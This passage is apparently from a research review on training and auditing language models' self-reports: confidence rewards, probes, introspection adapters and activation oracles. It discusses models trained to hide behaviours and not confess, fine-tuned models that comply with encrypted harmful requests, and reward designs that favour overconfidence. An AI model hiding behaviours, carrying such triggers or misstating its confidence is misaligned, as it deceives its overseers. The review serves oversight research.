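The confidence reward can favor overconfidence. The model writes eight answers to each question. The target for each stated confidence is a weighted average of the share of the eight that are correct and a 1 or 0 for whether this particular answer is correct. The reward is minus the distance between the stated confidence and this target. If five of the eight answers are correct and the two numbers count equally, the target is about 0.81 for a correct answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are correct then gets the highest average reward by always saying 81%, although it is right only 62.5% of the time. Using the share alone would avoid this, but when Ma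 and colleagues tried it, the calibration error rose to 0.209, perhaps because the model then had no reason to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, repeated the comparison and got a less favorable result. They trained Qwen3-8B, the same model that Ma and colleagues had used, and measured average accuracy on five math benchmarks:

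| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, no stated confidence | 63.8% |
| Correctness only, but the prompt asks for confidence | 60.2% |
| Separate credit for answer and confidence | 58.8% |
| Combined reward of Damani and colleagues | 53.9% |

Ni and colleagues compare the third row with the first and attribute the 5.0-point loss to learning both tasks in the same weights. But merely asking the correctness-only model to state its confidence lowered its score by 3.6 points (second row). Compared with that lower score, separate credit lost 1.4 points and the combined reward lost 6.3.

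In the corresponding comparison by Ma and colleagues, separate credit scored 3.4 points higher. Both averages include the two small AIME sets, so differences of this size could easily vary between runs. In both studies, separate credit preserved accuracy better than the combined reward. It is still unclear whether shared weights do some harm even with separate credit, but the decline in accuracy in Ni and colleagues' separate-credit runs as the confidence estimates improved suggests that they do.

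### When the explanation comes first

The order of the answer and the self-report also matters. A confession follows the answer, and Self-CTRL puts the rule in a separate conversation. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They added cues to questions, such as a professor's opinion about the correct option, and rewarded reasoning that let another model, the simulator, predict what the answer would have been without the cue. In other experiments, the simulator had to predict answers to related questions written by a model.

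The answer here depends on the reasoning, and training changes both together. To find out which change had improved the predictions, Hase and Potts used a second simulator that saw the answer but not the reasoning. In six of eight comparisons, the gain came from the reasoning. In the other two, on moral and legal questions, it came from the answers, which had become easier to predict without the reasoning.

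The largest gains came with cues. On a set of logic problems, a monitor reading the reasoning could detect 87% of cue-influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Task accuracy usually changed by at most one or two points.

To keep the answers stable, Hase and Potts mixed some of the model's existing responses to the altered questions into the training data. They included 80% of these responses in the experiments with cues but only 20% in those with related questions, where both cases of changed answers occurred. The two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, so a direct test of whether this share affects stability would have to vary only the share.

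## Experiments with separate heads, adapters and models

Mixing old responses into the training data limits drift, as an anchor does, but neither rules it out. Developers can rule it out by giving the prediction weights of its own, in one of three places:

- A head is a small extra output layer that turns the network's activations into a number, such as the chance of a refusal. If only the head trains, every weight that produces text stays the same.
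- An adapter, such as LoRA, adds weights that developers can switch on for self-reports and off for everything else. With the adapter off, the model behaves exactly as before.
- A second model reads the first one's activations or a record of its outputs. Training never touches the first model.

The model's behavior is guaranteed not to change, because the same weights give the same probabilities for the same input. Experiments are needed to show how well a separate predictor works, and whether it still predicts the model accurately after the model changes.

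### A head that predicts whether the model knows

In an early experiment, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*) added a head to models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. To make the labels, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times at temperature 1. If 20 answers were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know". The head therefore learned to predict how often the model answers correctly, which labels recorded at temperature 0 would not have shown.

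The table shows how well the largest model's head separated questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test questions | Head trained on trivia | Head trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
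| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained head could often rank unfamiliar questions, but its probabilities were mostly too low. It did respond sensibly to context. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

This head wasn't separate by the definition above, because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire network along with it. The labels came from answers sampled before that training, so the scores don't measure whether the fine-tuned network would still answer the same questions correctly. That doesn't matter if developers keep the original network for answering and use the fine-tuned copy only for P(IK), which makes the copy a second model. If they use the copy for both, they need to measure separately how much its answers have changed.

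### Why the gradient has to stop at the head

A head looks separate on a diagram even when it isn't. Suppose it reads activations h, which depend on the network's weights θ, and training minimizes L_text + c L_head, where c sets how much the head's loss counts. The gradient in θ is

∇L_text + c (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L_head/∂h.

The right-hand term pushes the network toward activations that make the head's job easier. A stop-gradient on h deletes this term, and the network then trains as if the head weren't there. (A small leak can remain if developers cap the combined size of all gradients in a step, because the head's gradient uses up part of the allowance. Separate caps fix this.)

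In the earlier example with three weights, b acts as the head, s as the activation it reads, and a affects only the refusal rate. Blocking the gradient at s keeps the refusal rate at 0.600 instead of letting it drift to 0.648, and the head still learns to predict 0.600.

The same example shows how a head can become inaccurate after further training. If that training raises a by 0.3, the refusal rate rises to 0.669 while the head still predicts 0.600. Raising s by 0.3 instead moves both to 0.669, because the head takes s as input. A real head takes thousands of numbers as input, and further training can change what they represent, so its predictions may not reflect either kind of change.

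Measuring what the gradient block protects would require training the same network with and without it and comparing the resulting behavior. None of the studies in this section does that. Teoh and colleagues' results show that this kind of gradient can change a transformer's hidden states, but they don't show whether it changes choices such as refusals.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) measured how much freezing the network reduces accuracy. Their forecaster reads one finished transcript from the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think and predicts how the model would behave in further runs. In one task, it predicts how much deleting each part of the question would lower the chance of the same answer. In the other, it predicts how often the model would repeat its answer to the unchanged question. The labels came from ten runs of each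 version of the question.

On the deletion task, the predictions of a head on the frozen network had a rank correlation of 0.245 with the measured effects, compared with 0.723 when the network beneath the head was also trained. On the repetition task, the correlations were 0.475 and 0.568. The higher figures come from training a separate copy of OLMo, so the model that people would use never changed. If a head on the frozen network is too weak, a developer can therefore train a copy instead of removing the block, but must then run two networks.

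### Reading the outcome in advance

Most recent heads leave the network frozen. Researchers call them probes, and the simplest is a weighted sum of activations. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict success from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For comparison, they trained a predictor that saw only which words the question contained. These are some of their AUROCs:

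| Model and task | Success rate | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, math | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, math, low reasoning effort | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, math, high reasoning effort | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the probe did no better than word counts, so it may have learned only which problems are hard. The middle rows suggest that the more a reasoning model works out after reading the question, the harder it is to predict its success beforehand. A nonlinear probe recovered much of the performance lost at high effort (0.76), but nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones at ranking problems by how often the model solved them.

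In *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), probes trained on trivia were better than the models' stated confidence at predicting whether the models would answer correctly on other factual datasets. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that these probes were much weaker on grade-school math, with AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.7. Where the probe is better, an auditor who can run it benefits, but the person talking to the model still gets the worse estimate, because training a head doesn't make the model's statements more accurate. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training models to state their confidence in words, but dropped it after early experiments showed no major gains.

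In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and wealth-seeking, rather than correctness. They cut responses off after each sentence, had the model finish each fragment ten times, and labeled the fragment with the share of completions that showed the behavior. On new prompts, the probes were 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether the behavior was more likely than not, with the highest accuracy for refusal.

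Probes trained only on finished answers, which is how developers usually build detectors, did much worse at predicting whether a refusal was coming. They had learned to recognize refusals that were already written.

Some outcomes depend on text the model has not yet generated. On one request, a DeepSeek model complied 70% of the time when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to". A probe that reads only the prompt can at best predict the average over such variations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes for predicting whether a model would later write a marker it had learned in training. The best one, applied just before the reasoning began, had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and its result was compatible with chance on two of them.

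### An adapter that describes what training put in

Heads give numbers for questions chosen in advance, so an auditor who doesn't know what to ask needs a report in words. *Introspection Adapters* trained an adapter to produce such reports. The paper fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks. It then trained a single adapter across all the copies, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behavior. A further training stage rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

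The comparison of auditing tools mentioned earlier used 56 models with hidden behaviors, all trained not to confess. With the adapter, the investigator included the right behavior among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter also worked on nine models of a kind that attackers could make through a fine-tuning service. These models comply with harmful requests if the requests are encrypted. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the missing refusals in 57.8% of attempts, though the reports never mentioned the encryption.

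These reports describe unseen behaviors, and some came from models trained quite differently from the 600 copies, but they don't predict what a model will do with a given request. The labels were the descriptions the researchers had used to create each behavior, and included no measured rates. Some copies never showed their assigned behavior when tested, but the researchers kept them in the training set because leaving them out made little difference. An adapter trained this way may report the behavior a model was trained to show, whether or not the model shows it.

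The adapter also reports mainly what fine-tuning has changed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a fine-tuned model's weights as θ₀ + τ and uses the adapter to describe the behavioral effect of τ, the difference from the base model. When the base model already had a hidden behavior before adapter training, only 8% to 10% of the original adapters' reports mentioned it, compared with 22% to 26% when fine-tuning had added the same behavior afterward. Without an adapter, the rate was zero. When attached to the ordinary base model, the adapter often reported behaviors from its training set that the model didn't have.

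An adapter's reports also depend on its training data. Adding copies with benign roles to the training set lowered the average rate at which adapters reported the hidden behaviors of the 56 test models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapters toward reporting harmless behavior.

The model that writes the report also differs from the model that acts, because the adapter is switched on only for the report. The coupling that Guo and colleagues found would therefore be a drawback here, and its absence in their low-rank adapters may favor this design. *Introspection Adapters* tested what the models reported but not how they handled ordinary requests with the adapter on, so a developer who leaves it on between reports has no measurement of its effect on those requests.

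Researchers first have to build and train hundreds of models, which takes a lot of work. They can then use one adapter to examine many fine-tuned versions of the same base model with little extra work.

### A second model that reads the first

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train oracles to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts, and guess the words before or after a passage. The oracles could extract secrets from some fine-tuned models, although their training included no activations from such models. When tested on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used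 the network's internals.

An oracle that appears to report a model's internal state may only be reconstructing the text the model has just read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked for this by giving three secret-keeping models identical text. A related kind of decoder gave a different answer for each model, which reconstruction of the text can't explain.

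The training data in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) came closer to predicting behavior on new requests than the secret-word tasks did. Another model split a piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, which the oracle had to answer from activations recorded during the first part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a set of varied tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. But oracles trained for specific narrow tasks never beat a linear probe. For a single yes-or-no behavior, the probe is at least as good and takes less compute.

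Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy test, one oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, which is chance level, but the probabilities behind those answers gave an AUROC of 0.83. An oracle meant to close the gap between what a network computes and what it outputs can therefore have the same gap itself.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no question-and-answer data. One model turns an activation into a description, another turns the description back into an activation, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The two models change together, much as in joint training, but the model under study stays frozen, so its activations can't become easier to describe.

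These descriptions contain information that the model doesn't readily give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B identified attributes of a text, such as an essay writer's native language, better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This held for almost every wording of the question, but the experiment tested hidden knowledge rather than future behavior. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a decoder that starts as a copy of the model it describes shares that model's prior assumptions, so a description may come from the decoder rather than the activation.

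A decoder can also become less reliable when the model it was trained on changes. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens*, training a new decoder for every fine-tuned model would cost more than the audit, so auditors will want to reuse an old one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), decoders still worked on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest model. Heavier training is a harder test, so a developer would have to check the decoder again after it.

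He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained separate models to forecast a frozen model's behavior. They recorded the frozen model's activations while it read each of 500,000 prompts, then trained the separate models to predict its average activation over the answer it then wrote. Probes for behaviors such as deception could use this predicted activation instead of the actual one. On new prompts, probes using the best simple forecaster's predictions beat probes using the prompt's activations for all four groups of behavior, although some gains were small.

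Activations from the older Qwen2.5 predicted the answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. This part of the study measured activations, not behavior, but the result suggests that most of the useful information was in the prompt, where any capable model could extract it. This is consistent with the mixed evidence for privileged access in the cross-prediction experiments.

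Training on a model's records can improve predictions of its behavior. On a category of factual claims that Levy and colleagues' forecaster hadn't trained on, its rank correlation on the deletion task was 0.565, compared with 0.463 for Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same transcripts. The forecaster generalized much less well to new datasets. On the repetition task, its correlations for those datasets were between 0.005 and 0.242 until it received some training on the new data. Starting from OLMo's own weights worked better than starting from random weights, but testing for privileged access would have required a comparison with a different pretrained model.

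### Acting on a separate prediction

A prediction from separate weights can still change behavior if someone uses it. Kortukov and colleagues had the model write several candidates for its next sentence and kept the one whose activations the probe scored highest, which steered the final behavior with almost no loss of quality. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a probe predicts whether a task requires a tool, and the system starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." The prediction is therefore in the model's context before it acts.

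To save computation, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a small head on a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model to read the reasoning of a frozen 27-billion-parameter agent and predict when more reasoning would no longer change its next action. To make the labels, they stopped the agent every 16 tokens and compared the action it would take with the one it chose after reasoning in full. On a shopping task, one setting cut reasoning by 42%, with a success rate of 42.8%, compared with 43.0% for full reasoning. The similar success rates don't show that the agent took the same actions, since it may have bought different things.

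In all three systems, the intervention is deliberate. But if developers later retrain the predictor on records from the running system, the intervention will affect the labels, because an agent that has just read "I need to use a tool" will probably use one even if it doesn't need to. To get clean labels, developers would have to erase some of these messages at random before the agent reads them and retrain only on those cases, as with the counterfactual oracle.
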